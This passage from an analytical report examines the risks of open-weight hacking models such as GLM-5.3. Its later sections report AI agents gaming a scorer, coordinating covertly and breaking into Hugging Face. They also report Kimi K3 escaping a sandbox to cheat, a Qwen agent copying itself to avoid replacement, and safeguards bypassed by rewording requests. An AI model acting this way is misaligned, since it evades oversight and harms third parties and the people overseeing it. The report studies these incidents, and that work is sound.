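Detailed counts exist only for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Claude lists candidate flaws. Outside security firms then try to reproduce them and report the real ones to the maintainers, although Anthropic also sends many reports directly without this check.

| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Fixed by maintainers |
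|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 45 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 26 August | 141 | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 209 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and fixes come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard posted on Openwall (2026), an open-source security site. The August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and apparently describe Anthropic's update of 26 August, two days before Z.ai released the weights and the window closed. Anthropic (2026) published the November figures, which include flaws found by Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models.

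At that point, maintainers had fixed at most 421 flaws, or 1.6% of the candidates. This number is uncertain because Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check the comparison against Anthropic's pages.

The 1.6% figure makes the programme look worse than it was, since nobody had reviewed most of the candidates. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 as real. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed, which was 12%, still low more than two months after the window had closed.

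Nobody has published how many users installed the fixes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a fix has landed after the report, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it widely. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine. The attacker could then run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but each device stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. The number of flaws Glasswing removed from people's machines before 28 August is therefore unknown, and for open-source software it must be far smaller than the number it found.

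People were the main constraint. Maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but this average presumably excludes flaws not yet fixed.

The pace of fixing also didn't improve. Maintainers fixed about 3.4 flaws a day between the May and August updates, and about 3.1 a day between August and November, even though the number of reports more than doubled. At the later pace, fixing the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports will be false or not worth acting on, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

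Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to accept a fix. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. This suggests that money and staff for open-source maintainers might have helped more during the window than a somewhat better model.

The flaws were also less serious on average than the headline suggests. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity found a larger gap in the ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. In one well-known case, Mythos reported five flaws in the file transfer tool curl,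 and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted one as a security flaw. Five reports are too few to say much about the whole programme.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict its model. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better.

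Anthropic also used an internal benchmark in which the model has to take control of which instructions a program runs next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. With only 100 tasks, this difference is too small to mean much either. The comparison with other open models is more informative, because GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero.

Researchers at Anthropic then worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a session in which the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into one exploit. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to read any file on the victim's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public, one of them in Chrome. This took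 eight hours, cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of human attention. The smaller model's result matters for lone attackers who can't run the full model, which needs at least 217 GB according to Cornelißen.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering a stock market listing. A report that an open rival is dangerous could help its business. But in the same report, Anthropic told customers that a free download could match Mythos Preview at building exploits, which is unlikely to help it sell its own models.

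Independent tests support the general finding that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. CAISI, which put it about four months behind leading American systems, also called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular reached the same conclusion from its own tests, which used 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. According to Pogorelec, the model had to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. In the three attacks it completed, it got from a single compromised application to internal services, operated remote desktops on other machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

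Three out of 13 is still well below the best closed models of the time. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a similar, though not identical, Irregular test. GLM-5.3 had caught up with an April model at building exploits, but the best closed models had improved since then.

Irregular also found a reason to treat scores on flaw-finding tests with caution. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory, although Irregular had told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. A model that has memorized the original version of an open-source program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this helps less when the flaw was already in the original.

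GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection. Fasano and colleagues could get past them with simple techniques that failed against Claude models, and could also produce a version of the model that rarely refused. Irregular encountered no refusals in its tests.

### Black October

About eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, so many serious flaws and attacks came to light within a few days that security professionals began to call the month "Black October". The known facts mostly don't suggest that this happened because the window had closed. Many of the events were discoveries by defenders, and the attacks have no known link to GLM-5.3.

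The most serious flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known. They let an attacker take control of a server remotely. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that two groups of defenders found them independently. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's frontier models as part of Patch the Planet, while Google's security company Wiz used its own models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made it work.

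PHP's maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of a fix, released on 21 October, so that website owners could prepare to install it, but the notice backfired. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and other people used AI to work out the details more than 12 hours before the fix was due. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. Several European governments took websites offline, and Cloudflare eventually detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. The fix didn't cover older versions of PHP, so volunteers had to prepare separate updates for them.

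Those attempts were real attacks, but they followed the leak. An attacker who has a public demonstration of the flaw doesn't need GLM-5.3 to find it. Nobody has shown which models, if any, the attackers used.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* describes other events from the same period. Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft reported that a hacker was using a tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Microsoft also issued its largest update ever, which fixed over 1,400 flaws, many of which defenders had apparently found using Claude. That update looks more like a delayed benefit of closed models than a cost of open ones.

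Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* cautions that attackers haven't necessarily exploited a newly disclosed flaw. It also mentions that update servers for the backup program AOMEI Backupper were compromised. That incident came up in the same online discussions, but it happened between April and July, before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

| Event | Flaw or attack | Known link to an open-weight model |
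|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Defenders found the flaws with AI, and attacks followed a leak | None |
| GitLab and Java flaws | Flaws, probably found with AI | None |
| Weak keys for website certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company | Flaw, possibly found with AI | None |
| Break-ins at over 100 companies | Attack using AI agents | None |
| ARTEX | Attack using an AI tool | None |
| AOMEI Backupper | Attack, April to July | None, and too early for GLM-5.3 |
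| Automated attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | Attack using open-source AI agents | Unclear, and too early for the GLM-5.3 weights |

The attack on Taiwan shows how easy it is to confuse these categories. According to Axios, the researchers who reported the attack found open-source AI agents. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct either an open or a closed model.

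Disclosures of flaws increased. The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that VulnCheck found the number of newly discovered flaws had doubled in a year, partly because of AI. Epoch AI saw a spike in disclosures even when it counted only reports from 21 major organisations, which excludes many low-quality submissions.

Experts disagree about how many attacks will follow. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expected "a couple years" in which every week would feel like a disaster. Stenberg thought AI tended to find exotic bugs that are hard for criminals to use. Sam Altman of OpenAI was worried about the backlog and said he no longer thought all the bugs could be fixed, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026).

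In November, OpenAI's researchers used the closed model GPT-6 Cyber to find more flaws in Firefox, and Google linked the automated framework exploit_agent to activity against French websites. Epoch's research attacks on Firefox are still the clearest demonstration of what GLM-5.3 can do to ordinary users.

No criminal attack using GLM-5.3 is known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because investigators often can't tell from a victim's network which model wrote an exploit.

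### What would have happened without the delay

Nobody can measure the value of the 143 days, because that would require comparing 2026 with a version of the year in which attackers had a model like Mythos Preview in April. If attacks stay rare, that may be because of Glasswing, or because GLM-5.3 is less useful to criminals than its scores suggest. If attacks increase, they might still have been worse without the delay.

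How much credit Glasswing deserves also depends on what defenders would have found anyway. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck reports that the security company AISLE found and fixed another flaw, in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, well before Anthropic reported it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

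These examples reduce the credit due to Mythos Preview, but the delay is still useful. If several groups of defenders can find a flaw independently, attackers probably can too, so fixing it early helps whoever finds it.

The PHP flaws were still unpatched when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and the fix came 54 days later. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could have found them, or that an attacker tried. But they affected some of the most widely used software in the world, so 143 days of searching by well-equipped defenders evidently didn't remove all the most important flaws.

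Restricting the model may also have held back defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves, but Glasswing had admitted only about 200 organisations by June. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping, so it used the open GLM-5.2. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. A general release of Mythos Preview in April would have helped many more defenders search their own code, but it would also have helped attackers and given maintainers even more reports to deal with.

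Comparing the organisations that joined in April with those that joined in June or never joined wouldn't settle the matter, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important. Such organisations attract more attackers and usually have larger security teams.

In a narrower and more informative test, researchers could give GLM-5.3 the old versions of programs that maintainers fixed before 28 August, and count how many of the flaws it can find and exploit. The delay could have made a difference for those flaws, provided that users had installed the fixes. The researchers would have to leave out any flaw whose details were public before Z.ai finished training the model, since GLM-5.3 might reproduce those details from its training data.

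## The case that the lag buys little safety

Even if researchers ran that test and found that GLM-5.3 could exploit most of the flaws that maintainers had fixed before its release, a sceptic could still say that the delay prevented little harm. Attackers may have had other ways in, or a lack of money, patience or laboratory skill may have limited them more than the lack of a better AI model. Other critics accept that the delay could be valuable but think that society wastes it or that it also holds back defenders.

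### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that debates about open models should focus on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, if criminals using closed models and ordinary hacking tools carry out 100 successful attacks a month, and a new open model would raise that to 110, delaying the model by five months would prevent 50 attacks. The other 500 would happen anyway. If the model wouldn't raise the number, delaying it would prevent no attacks, even if it looked very dangerous in tests.

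*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a conference at Columbia, summarises their method for assessing marginal risk:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence on how much the open model adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
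6. State the remaining uncertainty and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk of open models was low in some cases, but for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons they found too little research to measure it. Their findings don't establish that open models add no risk, and they concern the much less capable models of early 2024.

### Whether better AI is what attackers lack

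Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials to use.

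The core sequence consisted of keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use as a laboratory tool. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The AI group did better on some other measures:

- 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.
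- A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

These results suggest that AI gave novices modest help at most, but so few people finished the core sequence that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, even though a doubling would matter a great deal for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

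The trial can't show how much later models help. Most of the work used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left. The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a better model might not do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, or applying it to AI combined with specialised biology tools. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

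The researchers switched off the models' safety filters, so the trial is also informative about open models. If open models trail closed ones by a few months in biology, as they do in general ability, then by early 2026 anyone could download models roughly as strong as the ones tested. The trial is mildly reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show whether delaying the next ones is worthwhile.

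In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander gives another reason to doubt that AI is the main constraint. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. Alexander expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so governments would probably react to a small attack before a catastrophic one became possible. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in between, in which case the first AI-assisted attack could already be a very bad one.

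The argument is weaker for hacking, because AI has already supplied skills that some attackers lacked. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his own résumé on a server he used for attacks. According to the security researchers who examined that server, he often gave only vague instructions, and Claude researched the targets, wrote exploits and collected data.

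### Lambert's claim about an open Mythos

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought the release would have led to more security incidents, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new level of danger. He pointed to GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability that people had been able to download for over a month, and saw little public evidence that much had changed.

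Lambert said that people warning about open models had effectively made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause substantial harm of a new kind. He thought the prediction would probably prove wrong.

After the events of Black October, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and wasn't a security expert. He admitted that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive, forced change in how it works, and accepted that "fine" understates this for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

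Lambert collected statements from April to show that the warnings had been exaggerated, but some were stronger than others. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic had said that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Two months without a collapse count against Wiblin's statement much more than Anthropic's.

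GLM-5.3 is also a flawed test because its weights came out in late August, after defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for 143 days, which Fasano and colleagues describe as a head start. An uneventful September doesn't show that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April, unless the head start made little difference. Lambert could argue that it did make little difference, since maintainers had fixed few of the reported open-source flaws by then, but that leaves out companies' fixes to their own products.

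The nine weeks between GLM-5.3's release and Lambert's revision are also a short test, because criminals may need longer to build something like the setup behind Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. A fairer test would set a date and a level of harm in advance.

In April, Lambert called a lag of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He also guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, which would keep out most attackers. Both reasons for calm had weakened by August. GLM-5.3 arrived after less than five months, and one version needs only 217 GB, which fits on a handful of H100s, although the most compressed versions may be less capable than the one Anthropic tested.

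### Defenders who need open models

A delay also deprives defenders of open models, which are sometimes the only ones that will help them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, which SC Media says consisted of more than 17,000 actions. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and Anthropic's safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

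The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this let them do in hours what would usually take days. It also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a vetted model running on their own infrastructure before an incident. The company has a commercial interest in open models, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using them to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI's team got in touch.

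David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, concluded that the safeguards "actually impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). That seems right about this incident, but it doesn't follow that open models should arrive sooner. A closed developer could have approved Hugging Face for trusted access, but only before the attack, because an investigator can't wait days for approval. Delaying stronger open models also wouldn't have taken away GLM-5.2, which was already available.

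A longer lag would still hurt defenders who rely on open models. If every open release had come four months later, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model in July, which might not have been good enough. Some defenders can't send their data to anyone else, so trusted access doesn't solve their problem.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues more broadly that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same kind of capabilities that attackers can reach. This is persuasive once attackers have those capabilities. Before then, an open release gives them to both sides, and the effect depends on who can use them faster. A hospital that takes months to install fixes won't gain much from a model that finds more flaws, while an attacker could use it on the first day.

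### Leaks from closed models

The hacker in Addis Ababa used closed models, whose safeguards were supposed to stop him. He told them he was carrying out authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When he reworded those requests less aggressively, the models complied. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems.

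Newer models have stronger safeguards, but these can fail too. In June 2026 the US government blocked the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against use for hacking, according to Fortune.

An attacker can avoid safeguards altogether by obtaining the weights, as happened with Meta's restricted Llama model. A thief who wants to use a stolen model has no reason to announce the theft, so defenders might keep relying on a lag that has already ended for that attacker.

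Governments may not need to steal models if they can use those of domestic companies before release. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before publishing the weights. If the Chinese state has such early access, its hackers only have to wait for Chinese developers to catch up with American ones, and keeping weights closed makes no difference to that wait. However, there is no public evidence that the state had early access to GLM-5.3, and the hackers behind GTG-1002 used Claude even though they could have chosen a Chinese model.

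Leaks reduce the value of the delay without eliminating it. Commey's baseline assumes that attackers find a substitute after about a year on average. Suppose leaks are twice as common, so that attackers find one in about six months:

| Delay | Defenders' chance, baseline leaks | Defenders' chance, twice the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60% | 51% |
| 12 months | 70% | 56% |

The second six months of delay add about 11 percentage points before rounding with the baseline leaks, but only about 6 with twice the leaks. So leaks weaken the case for a longer lag more than the case for having any lag at all.

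Better safeguards also make a difference. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks that failed against Claude models got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own products. A determined attacker wouldn't stop at simple tricks, but many people who misuse AI aren't determined experts.

### Time that nobody uses

The lag doesn't protect anyone unless defenders use it to prepare. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyberattacks. But Axios reported that preparations were slow because officials in Washington were fighting one another and the industry couldn't agree on how to measure the risk.

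Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that societies normally hate preparing for a disaster but overreact once it starts, and gives 9/11, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as examples. He therefore expects governments to act after the first serious harm, and wouldn't spend political effort on restricting open models in advance.

If he is right, the delay may instead be useful because the first alarming incident can involve a closed model, as it did at Hugging Face, and governments can then react before an equally capable open model exists. They would have less time than if they had prepared in advance, but more than if the first incident came after an open release.

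Not every organisation wasted the time, either. Mozilla used the months after Mythos Preview's announcement to fix hundreds of flaws and speed up Firefox's updates. The organisations that did little usually lacked staff, money or access to the model. Their wasted time is a reason to provide those resources, and a longer delay alone would achieve little for them.

### Open models that improve after release

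An open model can become more dangerous months after its release, so the window may have no clear end. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored zero on the exploit benchmark on which GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. About two months of further training was therefore enough to greatly improve the hacking ability of the weights that people had downloaded in June.

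Z.ai has expertise, data and computing power that few attackers have, and it may have begun the work before it released GLM-5.2. A criminal group probably couldn't have done the same in two months, but another AI company or a government might have, perhaps without outsiders knowing.

Attackers can also improve a model's harness without changing its weights. The harness is the software that lets the model run programs, see the results and try again. Semgrep's tests on closed models suggest that it can matter a lot. Claude models found far more flaws when run in a harness built for finding them than in a general coding agent. Uren says security researchers are also getting better at finding bugs with open models weaker than the frontier. There is less evidence on how much a new harness helps an old open model carry out a complete attack.

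Defenders can use the same improvements, and a better harness usually helps closed models too, so open models don't necessarily catch up. But the improvements change what a measured lag means. An evaluator who tests an open model on its release day measures what it can do with that day's tools, so a model that looks safe in June needs another test in December. Toner worries about an extreme version of this, in which a new technique suddenly improves every model in circulation.

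### Saxe: weaker private models are the larger danger

Unlike those who think open models add little risk, Joshua Saxe thinks the dangerous ones are already here and that governments were restricting the wrong thing. Saxe told ChinaTalk that he started the team at Meta that tested frontier models for hacking ability. He wrote about GLM-5.2 in June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

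Saxe believes the fear of leaving logs had held attackers back, so he thinks a somewhat weaker model that leaves no logs can be more useful to them than Mythos. Most cybercrime doesn't depend on finding unknown flaws, the skill that made Mythos famous. Criminals also write malware, explore the networks they have entered and deceive victims, sometimes for weeks. Saxe thinks a private agent that helps with all of these tasks could change their work more than a model that excels at one. He expects criminals to sell access to open models on a black market, so their customers won't need their own hardware.

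Most defenders couldn't use Mythos, which ran on servers where Anthropic's staff could monitor it for misuse. Saxe wants to give the best closed models to many more defenders and to the companies that build their security products, even if some attackers get access too. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also calls the restrictions on Mythos excessive and probably counterproductive for security.

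Some evidence supports Saxe's view of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. But Saxe also repeated reports that it nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, while AISI and CAISI put its hacking ability closer to that of the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Saxe predicted that attackers would probably have their own breakthrough with AI agents before the end of 2026. The automated break-ins of October fit that prediction, though nobody has linked them to an open model.

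Saxe's argument also understates a risk of his remedy. An attacker who gets brief access to a model like Mythos could find an unknown flaw before anyone bans the account, and then exploit it for months. Logs would help investigators afterwards only if they knew which account to examine. Wider access is safer for work such as investigating break-ins than for building new exploits.

### Which arguments deny that the lag matters

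Some of these arguments imply that a longer lag would achieve little. Others are complaints about how people use it or measure it:

| Argument | Does it deny that the lag matters? | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack other things more than better AI | Yes, for the attacks where this is true | A larger laboratory trial with current models |
| An open Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine" | Mostly, but only for hacking | Tests of GLM-5.3 on flaws that defenders fixed before its release |
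| Defenders need open models | No, it says the delay has a cost | A comparison of what attackers and defenders gain from the same release |
| Closed access leaks | Partly, and most of all for states and skilled attackers | Counts of attackers who get past safeguards and of those who give up |
| The time goes unused | No, it says people use the lag badly | Measurements of how fast protection spreads during the delay |
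| Open models improve after release | No, it says the end of the window is uncertain | Repeated tests of old models with new tools |
| Private open models are already the larger danger | No, it says governments restrict the wrong models | Evidence of which models criminals use, and why |

Some of these arguments conflict, so a critic can't simply combine them. If closed models barely hinder attackers, as Uren's case suggests, an open release changes little for them. Saxe's alarm about GLM-5.2 makes sense only if monitoring had been holding attackers back, in which case the months before its release did provide some safety. Uren and Saxe may both be right, but about different attackers. The hacker in Addis Ababa left his name on a server and probably wasn't worried about logs, while a careful criminal group might have waited for a model it could run privately.

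## How the lag's value differs for misuse and loss of control

Uren and Saxe both worry about misuse, where people deliberately use AI to attack someone. Another danger is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they can't correct it. The lag directly affects misuse, but it probably helps less with loss of control, because the first system to get out of control may well be closed.

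The danger from misuse of a fixed capability grows with the number of people who can use it. Suppose one user in a million would use a certain model to attack a hospital. Among 10,000 vetted users, there is about a 1% chance that even one would do this, but among 10 million people with an open copy, about ten would. During the lag, fewer people can use the capability, and the closed developer's safeguards hinder some of the attackers who do get access. AISI also thinks about the lag this way, concluding that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before people can get today's frontier hacking capabilities without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

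The user's intentions matter much less for loss of control than for misuse. Well-meaning staff at a careful company could run the system that causes the disaster. The danger depends on how capable the system is, what it tries to do, and whether the people running it can notice dangerous behavior and stop it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during a hacking test inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that only OpenAI staff used, and a smaller part to the released model GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

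In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it let them install software packages from an internal server. OpenAI's technical report describes how they used that server to get out:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also made the server fetch internet pages for them.
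- In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI repaired it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later the agents were back online and had rebuilt the board by writing messages into folder names.
- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

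Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

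Those days of hacking gained the agents nothing. They had read online that the scorer also checks whether a solution exploits the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version didn't. Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part.

It's debatable how much this incident has to do with loss of control. Mitchell, a critic quoted in Scientific American, says "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and sees people who deliberately equip agents for harm as the more immediate danger. This is a fair objection to the view that the agents had developed a lasting hostile goal, since they were trying to pass a test. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't realise they had until a week later, when it stopped them. The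 incident is therefore good evidence of a temporary loss of control, but much weaker evidence that a model would resist its developer over the long term.

The open-weight lag couldn't have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so there was no release date to measure a lag from. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that the voluntary American scheme for approving new models couldn't have helped either, because the incident happened in a private research environment before the window for an audit.

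Closed weights did give OpenAI the chance to notice the problem, but it missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

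Other incidents have first appeared during testing. AISI reported that closed models took unsanctioned actions in the real world while it was testing them with their hacking filters switched off. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they hadn't escaped. Still, it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly outside the laboratory without specific prompting.

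### Unauthorised behaviour by open models

Kimi K3 is the best-known open model to get around a restriction in 2026. The security company Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the sandbox blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. Kimi K3 found this gap, used ordinary tools to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, and looked up the test's answers. It didn't exploit an unknown flaw or break into anyone's systems.

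This is good evidence that a widely available model will cheat when cheating is easy, but weak evidence that the model could get out of control, because the sandbox already had a way out. Given its results in UK AISI and CAISI's hacking tests, Kimi K3 would probably have had more trouble with a properly sealed sandbox. Frontier Security's chief executive also told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. That claim is about misuse, and is little evidence of what the model does when nobody asks it to hack.

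But the Kimi K3 result is in one way more worrying than the American cases, because people already run Kimi K3, while those cases involved unreleased models or reduced safeguards.

The broadest survey is a Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested limits. It found no evidence that any of the agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

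Most of these were controlled experiments, and researchers designed many of them to provoke failures. At Fudan University, an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found information that it would be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. In a simulated contest for business contracts, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made at least one false claim in 84% of sessions. Models from American companies behaved similarly in the contest, so this result is not evidence that open models are more deceptive.

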